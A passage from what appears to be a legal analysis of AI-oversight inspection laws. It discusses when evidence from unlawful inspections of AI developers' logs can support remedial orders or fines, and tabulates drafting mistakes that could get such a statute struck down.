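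The Court remarked in that case that presumably nobody would exclude evidence to stop an agency from ordering repairs at a leaking hazardous waste dump. An AI agency could therefore very probably use the log to make the developer secure its monitor, since the danger would continue if officials had to ignore the log.

It is less clear whether the agency could use the log to support a fine. The case note *The Seventh Circuit Adopts a Good Faith, Reasonable Belief Exception* describes a 1982 decision that let OSHA use evidence from an inspection under an invalid warrant because the inspectors had reasonably relied on the warrant. But in a case available on Justia, the commission that hears OSHA disputes excluded evidence because the warrant application had not justified the inspection, and it refused to make an exception for good faith.

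In *Smith Steel Casting Co. v. Brock* (1986), the Fifth Circuit sensibly held that OSHA could use unlawfully obtained evidence to correct a hazard, but could use it to punish past violations only if its inspectors had acted in good faith. Congress could write the same distinction into an AI law instead of leaving it to the courts.

If a court struck down the inspectors' powers, much of what they had already found could still be admitted as evidence under the good-faith exception. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), a Chicago detective found stolen cars at a wrecking yard during a warrantless inspection authorized by state law. A federal court held the law unconstitutional the next day, but the Supreme Court allowed the evidence in a criminal case because the detective had reasonably relied on the statute. The exception would not apply to an AI inspection if the Act was obviously unconstitutional,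 a court had already blocked the power, or the search went beyond the Act's limits.

A developer therefore cannot count on keeping its logs out of a civil case after officials have read them. This gives it a strong reason to sue early, which makes it more important for the drafter to get the statute's text right before the first inspection.

### Drafting mistakes to look for

The mistakes most likely to get an inspection law struck down are often visible in a few words of its text. The table starts with the failure to give developers a chance to object, because that mistake is the easiest for a developer to challenge before any inspection takes place.

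| Mistake | How it shows in the text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No chance to object | "Shall immediately provide," or a deadline with no court or other neutral person to hear objections | A court blocks the demand power |
| Extra time only at officials' discretion | "The agency may extend the deadline" | The extension does not save the law, because officials can refuse or withdraw it |
| Penalties that build up during review | "For each day after the date of the demand" | A court blocks the penalties, and perhaps the demand power too |
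| Inspectors choose the company and the time | "At any reasonable time" or "as the agency considers necessary" | The warrantless power fails the three-part test |
| Closely regulated status by declaration | "Frontier AI is a closely regulated industry," with no operating rules | The court decides for itself, and probably disagrees |
| Unlimited scope | "All records relating to artificial intelligence" or "this Act or any other law" | A court narrows or quashes a subpoena, and strikes down a warrantless power |
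| Record-keeping that doubles as inspection | "Keep logs and make them available to any official" | The duty to keep logs survives, but the access does not |
| A federal fine that binds before trial | "Shall pay within 30 days," interest on unpaid fines, or loss of a license for not paying | The fine probably fails under *Jarkesy* |
| Several powers in one sentence, with no fallback | "May enter, inspect, copy and penalize" | The agency loses lawful powers along with the unlawful one |
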